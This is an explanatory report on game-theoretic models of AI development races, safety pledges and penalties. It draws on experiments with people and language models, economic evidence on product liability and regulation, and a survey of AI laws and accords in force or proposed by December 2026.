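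The simplest extension is an agreement that takes effect only if all N developers sign. If any developer refuses, they all take risks. Each developer then earns 1/N if all sign and (1 − p_r) × s/N otherwise. The selection boundary is still 1 − 1/s for any N. But pledging would spread more slowly, because a pledger gains only in a group where everyone pledges. If half of all developers were willing to sign, a pledger in a five-developer race would be in such a group only one time in 16.

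Requiring everyone to sign also lets a single developer block the agreement. If the other four signed anyway and stayed safe, the one that refused would win the whole prize, and each of the four would have been better off refusing too.

Pairwise agreements avoid this problem only if each race involves a separate product. A company that builds one general-purpose model for several markets can't develop it safely when competing with a rival that signed and riskily when competing with one that refused.

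### Risks that the developers do not bear

Pledges lead developers to the behaviour that is best for developers. If a disaster harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth (h = 1), risk-taking at s = 1.5 benefits developers and outsiders combined only when the disaster probability is below 0.17. Between 0.17 and 0.33, both developers prefer to decline the agreement and take risks. They face no penalty because they made no pledge, and outsiders bear the harm.

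Making developers compensate outsiders in full would correct this, at least if they could afford to pay. Each of two risky developers would then expect to earn

(s/2) × [1 − p_r × (1 + h)].

Substituting this for (1 − p_r) × s/2 in the pledge table gives a selection boundary of (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h), which is the limit for everyone's combined welfare. At h = 1, developers would act safely when the risk is above 0.17, whereas compensation without pledges left them taking harmful risks up to 0.39. The two measures complement each other because pledges remove the advantage of a head start and compensation makes developers count the harm to others.

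### Why Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves little

Gan's model of three AI laboratories seems to suggest the opposite. When one laboratory slows to the pace that would suit all three, the probability of catastrophe falls only 27% as much as it would if a rule bound them all. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves 28% to 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan concludes that laboratories would break a voluntary pledge to go slowly, because each would gain by speeding up again.

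Much of the disagreement comes from what the pledge requires. Gan's careful laboratory holds back whatever its rivals do, so they can profit from its restraint. In Han and colleagues' model, pledgers hold back only for a rival that does the same, and one-sided restraint achieves nothing there either. The voluntary pledge that Gan expects to fail also carries no penalty, and without one, cheats would take over in Han and colleagues' model too. If all three laboratories signed a pledge with an effective penalty for breaking it, that pledge would be equivalent to Gan's common rule.

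Gan also assumes that each laboratory chooses one level of research for the whole takeoff, so none can respond when another breaks its pledge. If all three instead knew that a single refusal would set off a full race, each would have good reason to sign, since the common rule more than triples their expected payoff.

Carrying out that threat would be much more dangerous in Gan's model, however, because a catastrophe would harm all three laboratories, whereas a pledger that starts taking risks in Han and colleagues' model endangers only its own winnings. In Gan's main scenario, if a refusal to sign led all three laboratories to race, the probability of catastrophe would be 75%, compared with 57% if one of them still held back. A laboratory that took this danger seriously might be reluctant to race, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to sign.

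## Evidence on how developers respond to risk and penalties

In the race models, the probability of disaster largely determines which behaviour spreads. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment that shows how people behave in such a race.

### People in a simulated race

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played the role of a company and raced once against one other participant. In every round, both chose safe or risky development without seeing the other's choice, and then saw each other's move, progress and earnings. The speeds and payoffs per round came from Han and colleagues' example, with risky moves 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The participant who had gone further won 100 points, worth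 £2.

As in the model, a participant who won or tied could lose everything to a disaster. The probability of disaster rose with the share of risky moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants' choices from the second round onwards. For the last column of the table, Pham and colleagues calculated the prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model when developers follow payoffs closely.

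| Maximum disaster probability | Participants | Risky moves | Risky moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| **60%** | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to take fewer risks at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but risk-taking was practically the same at both. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their moves. To measure that attitude, they had each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, but people who chose bolder gambles did not take more risks in the race.

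The researchers added the 10% group after behaviour in the first two groups had departed from the model. People in this group took somewhat more risks than those in the others. (The caption to one of the paper's charts gives this difference the wrong way round.) The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and is not significant in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

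These results fit poorly with a theory in which risk levels determine behaviour. The model predicts that risky moves almost disappear between 60% and 90% risk, but no such drop occurred. The model came closest to the data when payoffs had little influence on whom developers copied (β was 0.01) and developers tried a behaviour at random 5% of the time. With that much noise, the sharp boundaries between zones become gradual changes.

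However, the experiment could not test imitation, the model's central process. Each person raced once, against one rival, so nobody could see which behaviour did best across many races and copy it. The results are therefore evidence against using the zones to predict how developers will behave in a new kind of race, but weaker evidence about where an industry would end up after years of imitation.

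### What the participants' choices cost them

If developers respond to risk as weakly as these participants did, a penalty could also be useful in cases where it is unnecessary under the theory. The following figures, newly calculated from the experiment's payoffs, show the average points per person in a nine-round race, assuming for simplicity that both rivals take risks in the same rounds.

| Maximum disaster probability | Both always safe | Both take risks as often as participants did | Both always risky |
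|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 42.6 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 31.6 | 6.8 |

At 90%, a rule that made everyone behave safely would have raised average earnings by about 27 points, although according to the model, safe behaviour would spread there anyway. At 10%, the same rule would have lowered average earnings by 1.6 points. This loss is small partly because going faster does not bring the prize any sooner in this version of the race.

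Fernández Domingos and Han changed only the maximum risk and kept the rules of competition the same. They did not test a penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether a fine, a loss of speed or a broken-pledge penalty would have reduced risky moves, or reduced them too far. People hardly reacted when the expected loss from a disaster rose by half, but penalties could still have a larger effect, because a certain and immediate loss could influence people more than a chance of losing everything at the end. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability and binding commitments among the measures that later experiments could try.

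The stakes were also tiny compared with those of a real company, and a disaster harmed only the person who took the risk. Developers who answer to investors, regulators and injured customers might be more cautious, or under more pressure to win.

### Reacting to a rival

Since neither prediction held, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people took more risks after their rival took one. In the simplest regression that includes the course of the race, a rival's risky move multiplied the odds of a risky reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who opened with a risky move also tended to take more risks later.

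Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to particular moves. Two people who both like taking risks will appear to copy each other even if neither pays attention to the other. The preregistered type of regression allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In it, a rival's risky move multiplied the odds of a risky move by only about 1.3 for someone who had just played safe, compared with 1.9 in the main regressions. The lower estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

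The evidence is weaker for the other pattern, which gives the paper its title, that falling behind leads people to take risks. When both rivals had just played safe, each step that a person was behind raised the odds of a risky move by about a third in the fullest regression. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the regression left out the person's opening move. After someone had just taken a risk, the estimated effect was reversed, and people who were ahead were slightly more likely to take another.

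People get ahead partly by taking risks, so risk-takers tend to be in the lead. That could hide a real effect of falling behind on how much risk people take. An experiment that randomly placed people ahead or behind would separate the effect of position on risk-taking from the effect of risk-taking on position.

If people react strongly to a rival's risky moves, preventing the first risky move could matter more than raising the penalty for each. This would favour arrangements such as safety pledges, where each side's restraint depends on the other's. It would also mean that a penalty on one developer could change the behaviour of rivals who face no penalty.

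### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as the players. They first checked whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. The table gives its accuracy by type of question.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
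| Updating the state of the race after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model can therefore state the rules correctly and choose plausible moves while miscalculating the game. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But Pham and colleagues did not run the same check on the seven newer models whose moves they compared with people's.

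In the first five rounds, the share of risky moves among those seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 took risks in nearly every decision when the maximum disaster probability was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, matching the theory's sharp boundary much more closely than people did. Each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people's strategies varied widely.

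Small changes in wording had large effects. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised its share of risky moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulated races with language models are therefore an unreliable guide to how firms would respond to a penalty. Pham and colleagues also did not include regulation in their simulations.

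### Product liability and research

Firms have long faced penalties for unsafe products. Laufer and colleagues consider it prohibitive to measure the effects of every possible AI rule, but economists have studied several older rules in other industries. These studies show when penalties reduced innovation and by how much. None of them measures the probability of a disaster or the speed gained by skipping precautions, so they can't show whether a penalty fell in an innovation zone or a dilemma zone.

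The most direct comparison is product liability, the duty to compensate people for harm from defective products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their liability insurance costs to measure their exposure. Firms with higher liability costs did more research on new products, until costs became very high and the relationship turned negative. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15%.

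Firms can respond to liability by designing safer products, which also takes research. In the race model, a developer can only follow the known precautions or skip them, so a penalty can slow innovation but not redirect it toward safety. The model may therefore overstate the harm from moderate penalties.

Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at a single point in time, so other differences between the firms could explain part of the result. For instance, firms that develop many new products might pay more for insurance because new products are riskier. Higher research spending also doesn't prove that the extra research was valuable.

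The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found a similar pattern in several American states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. According to *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016), medical device patents fell by 14% in those states, although many in the industry had expected the change to encourage innovation. The fall was largest in fields with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. A likely reason is that doctors who face less liability have less use for devices that reduce the risk of injury.

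### What happens during a lawsuit

The threat of liability may encourage safer designs, but a lawsuit already under way takes up money and attention. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of a new device in the same product category. Such litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in the category also introduced fewer devices, though the effect was smaller.

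The decline did not spread to other product categories, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Firms did not file fewer patents during the decline. The pattern looks more like a delay than a loss of ideas, although a seven-year delay can matter a great deal to a patient who needs the device.

Lawsuits might follow from problems that would have discouraged new products anyway. To address this, Galasso and Luo used two features of the regulatory system that changed the likelihood of a lawsuit for other reasons:

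- From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept some reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public couldn't see, which made lawsuits over those devices less likely.
- In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval under the FDA's strictest process protected devices from many claims under state law, and lawsuits over such devices fell.

In both comparisons, litigation reduced the number of new devices. But devices that firms introduced during or after litigation were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and firms filed more safety-related patents. The lawsuits therefore changed which products firms developed as well as how soon they introduced them. The evidence comes from large firms, and smaller ones might be less able to wait out a lawsuit or redesign a product.

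### When suppliers of medical implants withdrew

A much wider loss followed when liability fell on companies with little control over safety. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied the aftermath of two scandals involving jaw implants and silicone breast implants. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied Vitek with a plastic-like raw material called a polymer.

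Large chemical companies earned only a small part of their revenue from implants but faced enormous potential liability. They could not easily tell which implant makers used their materials safely. Many stopped supplying makers of permanent implants altogether, including those whose products had nothing to do with the scandals.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Applications for FDA approval fell as well, so the effect extended to finished products. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers outside the United States.

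The decline affected firms of every size but was smallest among the six companies with the most patents, which could offer suppliers insurance or find materials abroad. Patents of every quality declined, including the most cited, so the ideas lost to the withdrawal were not all marginal. DuPont and the other suppliers kept patenting new polymers at the same rate because most of their customers were in other industries.

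This case is the closest parallel to an unconditional sanction. The penalty did not depend on how safe an implant was, and suppliers responded by no longer selling materials to safe and unsafe makers alike. But the cause was a misdirected penalty rather than a race. A supplier can't run safety tests on another company's finished device, while a risky developer in the race model could follow the precautions but chooses not to.

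Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers of raw materials from liability if their materials were sound and they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant makers remained liable. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later, which suggests that redirecting a penalty, without removing it, can undo some of the damage. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as illustrative. They saw no later surge of patents to make up for the missing ones, so the lost work was probably not just postponed. The journal version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), keeps the main conclusions.

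### Privacy law and missing apps

Broad regulation is also difficult to study because it is hard to find anyone the rule did not affect. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, covers any firm in the world that processes the personal data of EU residents. Violators can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

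*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular, reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a given time, fell almost as much, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed.

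Janßen and colleagues then built a model of the app market to estimate the long-run effect. They concluded that the lower rate of entry would reduce consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by 32% and total app use by about 31%.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) doubt that the law caused most of this, because Google was carrying out the first major clean-up of its store at the time. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it had also begun to remove apps without privacy policies. The store lost almost 117,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no comparable drop.

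Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the timing did not fit, but the Oxford critics say that Janßen's team missed the clean-up. The objection is strong for the apps that disappeared and weaker for new apps, though better screening by Google could have kept some of those out as well.

The comparison with Apple is also imperfect. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so neglected apps had already been disappearing from Apple's store. If the law mainly drove out neglected apps, it would have removed fewer from Apple's store for that reason.

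Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019 about the law's effects, which provides some evidence that does not depend on the app counts. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Developers who had left the business could not answer, so the survey may understate the effect. The answers strongly suggest that the law had some effect on apps, but they don't establish that it removed a third of them.

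### French firms with 49 employees

Some rules apply only to firms above a certain size, which makes their effect easier to isolate. French firms with at least 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms with new patents drops sharply just below this threshold.

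Firms near the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to regulation, so Aghion and colleagues studied how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally patented more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. A successful invention would have made them grow, which would have subjected them to the extra rules.

From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. In their model, this lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and reduces welfare by the equivalent of a 2.2% cut in consumption. Most of the loss comes from less innovation by firms already above the threshold rather than by firms waiting below it.

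The effect was limited to small improvements. Patents in the top 10% by later citations showed no clear decline near the threshold, unlike in the implant case, where the number of the most valuable patents also fell. A firm has little reason to accept the extra rules for a minor gain in sales, but it may accept them for a major invention. Allowing for this difference reduces the estimated loss of innovation to 5.3%.

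These employment rules show that a rule can slow firms it doesn't yet apply to. An AI rule that began at a fixed number of employees could likewise make developers hesitate as they approached that number. The employment rules don't concern dangerous products, though, so they don't show how firms respond to penalties for taking risks.

### Less innovation and lower welfare

A fall in patents or new products shows over-regulation only if the loss exceeds the value of the harm that the rule prevents. Most of the studies do not measure that value, and even those that estimate a welfare loss count mainly the cost of the rule.

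| Study | Estimated loss | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Galasso and Luo on implants** | $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year | Much of the benefit of fewer failures |
| **Janßen and colleagues** | 32% of consumer surplus from apps | The value of better privacy |
| **Aghion and colleagues** | Equal to 2.2% of consumption | What employees gain from the rules |

The estimate for implants covers pacemakers, cardiac catheters, and artificial knees and hips. It combines the number of operations in 1992 with later estimates of how much doctors, patients and manufacturers gain from having one more device to choose from. The lower figure assumes that hospitals would have considered a typical new device much less often. Galasso and Luo warn against drawing strong conclusions from either number.

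If we value a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the reduction in implants would have to prevent between 410 and 1,190 deaths a year, or an equivalent number of injuries, to make up for the estimated loss. That number is not absurd for an entire industry of life-supporting devices, but Galasso and Luo's study offers no evidence that the missing devices would have been that dangerous.

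If the law reduced consumer surplus from 100 to 68, the gain in privacy would have to be worth at least 32 to app users to offset the loss. That is almost half of what they still get from the remaining apps. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law took effect, although this partly continued an earlier trend. They did not estimate how much users valued this change.

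The litigation study comes closest to measuring both the harm that penalties prevent and the harm they cause, since it finds that firms introduce fewer but safer new devices. It doesn't put a value on either effect. A firm that introduces four devices instead of seven might help patients more or less, depending on how many injuries the safer designs prevent and how much the missing devices would have helped.

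Measuring developer welfare, as the race models do, would not settle these cases either. Patients, doctors and hospitals bear $10.6 billion of the $11.9 billion loss in the higher estimate for implants, and manufacturers bear only $1.2 billion. A calculation limited to developers would omit nearly 90% of the loss from the missing devices, along with any injuries that their absence prevented.

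## How far AI laws penalise risk-taking as such

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 penalises every developer who skips safety precautions, as the unconditional sanction in the race models does. Their penalties instead apply to particular systems, categories of use, injuries and broken promises. The broadest penalties are in bills that have not passed.

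| Rule | What triggers the penalty | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US)** | Building or possessing certain systems | 20 years in prison | Proposed |
| **EU AI Act, prohibited practices** | Selling or using certain systems | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Neglecting duties that come with certain uses | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
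| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Harm from a defective product | Full compensation | Covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | Breaking a published safety plan, or failing to publish or report | $1 million per violation | In force |
| **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** | Nothing | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

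Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

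The bill would also pause work on less capable systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a federal charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

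The bill's widest provision covers "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six listed traits, which include the capacity to automate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already do this, so by their own description the ban would cover systems that companies use now. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

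Like an unconditional sanction, the ban would apply whatever the probability of disaster. But in Han and colleagues' race model, a penalised developer can switch to safe development and still compete for the prize, whereas the ban would outlaw the prize itself, however carefully developers worked. The model cannot justify such a ban, because safe development carries no risk in the model and requiring precautions is therefore always better than stopping the race.

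The case for a ban therefore depends on a danger that precautions can't remove. Suppose that some probability of disaster remains even when every developer is careful, and that a disaster costs outsiders h times the prize. If we ignore ordinary income, stopping the race is better than running it safely when the remaining probability is above

1 / (1 + h).

The remaining risk has to exceed 10% if outsiders would lose nine times the prize, but only 0.1% if they would lose 999 times the prize. Sanders argues that companies are losing control of their technology, in effect claiming that the remaining risk is high and the possible harm enormous.

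The approval system that would follow the pause is closer to the model's unconditional sanction, because a developer could comply by taking precautions. It would still apply to every system above the computing threshold, including any that turned out to be harmless.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, has a similar structure without the ban. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Under the text on congress.wiki, anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, whether the system was dangerous or harmless. However, the penalty would be for failing to cooperate with evaluators, so a careful developer would be fined for withholding information, while a careless one might avoid a fine by cooperating.

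A British bill targets superintelligent AI and its precursors, with possible fines or imprisonment. It is a private member's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### What the European Union already bans

The EU AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. They include building facial recognition databases from indiscriminately collected photographs, and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Some of these prohibitions depend on harm. For example, the ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

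A further ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

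The race model hardly applies to an app made to undress people in photographs. In the model, risky development is a gamble that usually turns out well, but such an app does harm whenever someone uses it as intended, so the penalty suppresses no beneficial risk-taking.

The comparison works better for general image generators, which have many legitimate uses. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may sell an AI system in the EU if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. A company that omits these safeguards to launch sooner resembles the model's risky developer. This rule could over-regulate if the safeguards delay a useful product or block legitimate images such as medical illustrations. But much of the harm falls on the people in the images rather than the developer, and counting that harm shrinks the innovation zone.

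So far, the more visible problem is enforcement. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but small operators may have little to fear from the fines. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act caps each fine at the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher, so a website with a turnover of €1 million a year could pay at most €70,000. If authorities fined one such site in ten, the average fine across all of them would be no more than €7,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market.

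Another rule took full effect on December 2, when a grace period for older systems ended. It requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable format. The duty applies to harmless and dangerous generators alike, but a uniform duty need not be heavy. If marking delayed a product by only 1%, s would be 1.01, and in the race model skipping the step would benefit developers as a group only when the resulting risk was below about 1%.

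### Duties for high-risk uses

Most of the AI Act's safety requirements depend on what a system is for. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and security. These requirements are the part of the Act closest to the race model's safety precautions.

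None of these duties applies yet, so as of December 2026 no firm can be fined for neglecting them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Firms may still hesitate in anticipation, as French firms did when they approached the threshold of 50 employees.

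The delay could also encourage haste. Under the Act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can avoid requirements that a rival launching in January 2028 must meet. The deadline makes finishing early more valuable, which is the incentive that leads developers in the model to take excessive risks.

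The AI Act's categories are more selective than a penalty on all risky development, but they do not measure the risk of each system. A hiring tool that makes few serious mistakes falls in the same category as one that makes many. However, the Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task and do not profile people. In the earlier example of a regulator unsure of the risk, a classification that was right 80% of the time did somewhat better than a blanket penalty, but nobody has measured how accurate the Act's categories are.

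The Act's duties also generally don't cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a company can develop as quickly as it likes as long as it meets the requirements before launch. In the model, this is like letting a risky developer finish first but withholding the prize until it has taken the precautions. With perfect enforcement, this would have the same effect on behaviour as a large speed penalty, and rules for uses that were actually low-risk would likewise suppress beneficial risk-taking.

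Enforcement through fines alone would be uneven. For neglecting high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. Consider a race between two developers for a market worth €10 million:

- A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face a fine of at most €60,000, or 0.6% of the prize.
- A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, or 30 times the prize.

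In the model's short race between two developers, the fine that matched the welfare boundary was two thirds of the prize. The start-up's maximum fine is far too small to deter harmful risk-taking, while the large company's is big enough to deter nearly any risk-taking. Authorities setting the actual fine must consider how serious the violation was, the damage it caused and whether the company acted deliberately, so actual fines are less uniform than the model's sanction.

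The Act puts general-purpose models in their own category. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, though it can argue that its model does not present systemic risks. The American bill would pause development at practically the same level of computing, whereas the Act only adds duties.

### Compensation for harm

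Liability law comes closest to making developers pay for the damage they cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and requires manufacturers to compensate people for death, injury, property damage and some loss of data caused by defective products. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the directive does not cap compensation.

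The directive makes developers liable only when they cause harm, so one that skips precautions and harms nobody pays nothing. In the short race between two developers, full compensation never suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial overall. The directive falls short of full compensation because it covers individuals but not businesses, and excludes some kinds of harm that AI can cause. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, which may leave victims to bear the least familiar risks.

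Liability can also strengthen other rules. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a developer that neglected one could be fined and also find it harder to defend itself in court.

### Broken promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

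The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own plan, fails to publish required documents, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious safety incident. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Taking a risk is not itself a violation, so a company can release a model after limited testing without a fine if its plan allows this and it publishes the required information honestly.

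Among current laws, SB 53 is therefore the nearest to Han and colleagues' proposal to penalise only broken pledges, but it differs from their proposal in three respects:

- **Developers can't decline.** Large developers have to publish a plan, whereas the model's developers can refuse to pledge. Since each company largely chooses what to promise, it can protect itself by promising less.
- **Promises do not depend on rivals.** Unlike a pledger in the model, a Californian developer must follow its plan even if a competitor's is much weaker.
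- **Promises can change.** A company may revise its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pledge in the model lasts for the whole race.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million. If the prize in a short race between two developers were $10 billion, a fine on pledge-breakers would have to reach about $6.7 billion to deter cheating throughout the dilemma zone, which is equivalent to more than 6,600 violations fined at the maximum. The law may still influence companies through their reputations, which Han and colleagues consider a stronger deterrent than a weak penalty.

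The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026 by President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, has no fines. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

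An accord without penalties can't over-regulate in the way the race models describe, but it may also have little effect. An auditor might find that a company has dropped its controls, but the company doesn't have to publish the audit, so its rivals might never find out.

Even successful audits could have a smaller effect than expected. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same pace. But they respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing power used for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Gan's model does not measure how well the audits would work.

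The signatories leave open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. California's law could already give them some legal force, because a company that included the accord's audits in its published safety plan and then skipped them could face a fine for breaking the plan.

### A prescribing permit that loosens in stages

In the United States, only licensed clinicians can ordinarily prescribe medicine. This rule applies to acne creams as well as powerful heart drugs, so it is much like an unconditional restriction on AI. Utah has begun to relax it for one product.

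Since October 5, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments in Utah, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and checks only a weekly sample after that. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

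The pilot resembles the adaptive limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, under which a developer can expand as evidence comes in. It also meets the main condition for learning from use, since the harm from a bad acne prescription is usually limited and reversible. But it will produce only modest evidence. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 3% at the conventional 95% confidence level, and after 500 patients without a serious injury it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be reassuring enough for a skin cream, but not for a drug that can kill, and the method would be useless for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

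### The dispute over over-regulation

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the strongest complaint. In a statement for ITIF (2026), he argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". A ban, he says, would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs because of predictions about what AI might become. He adds that China would continue anyway, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

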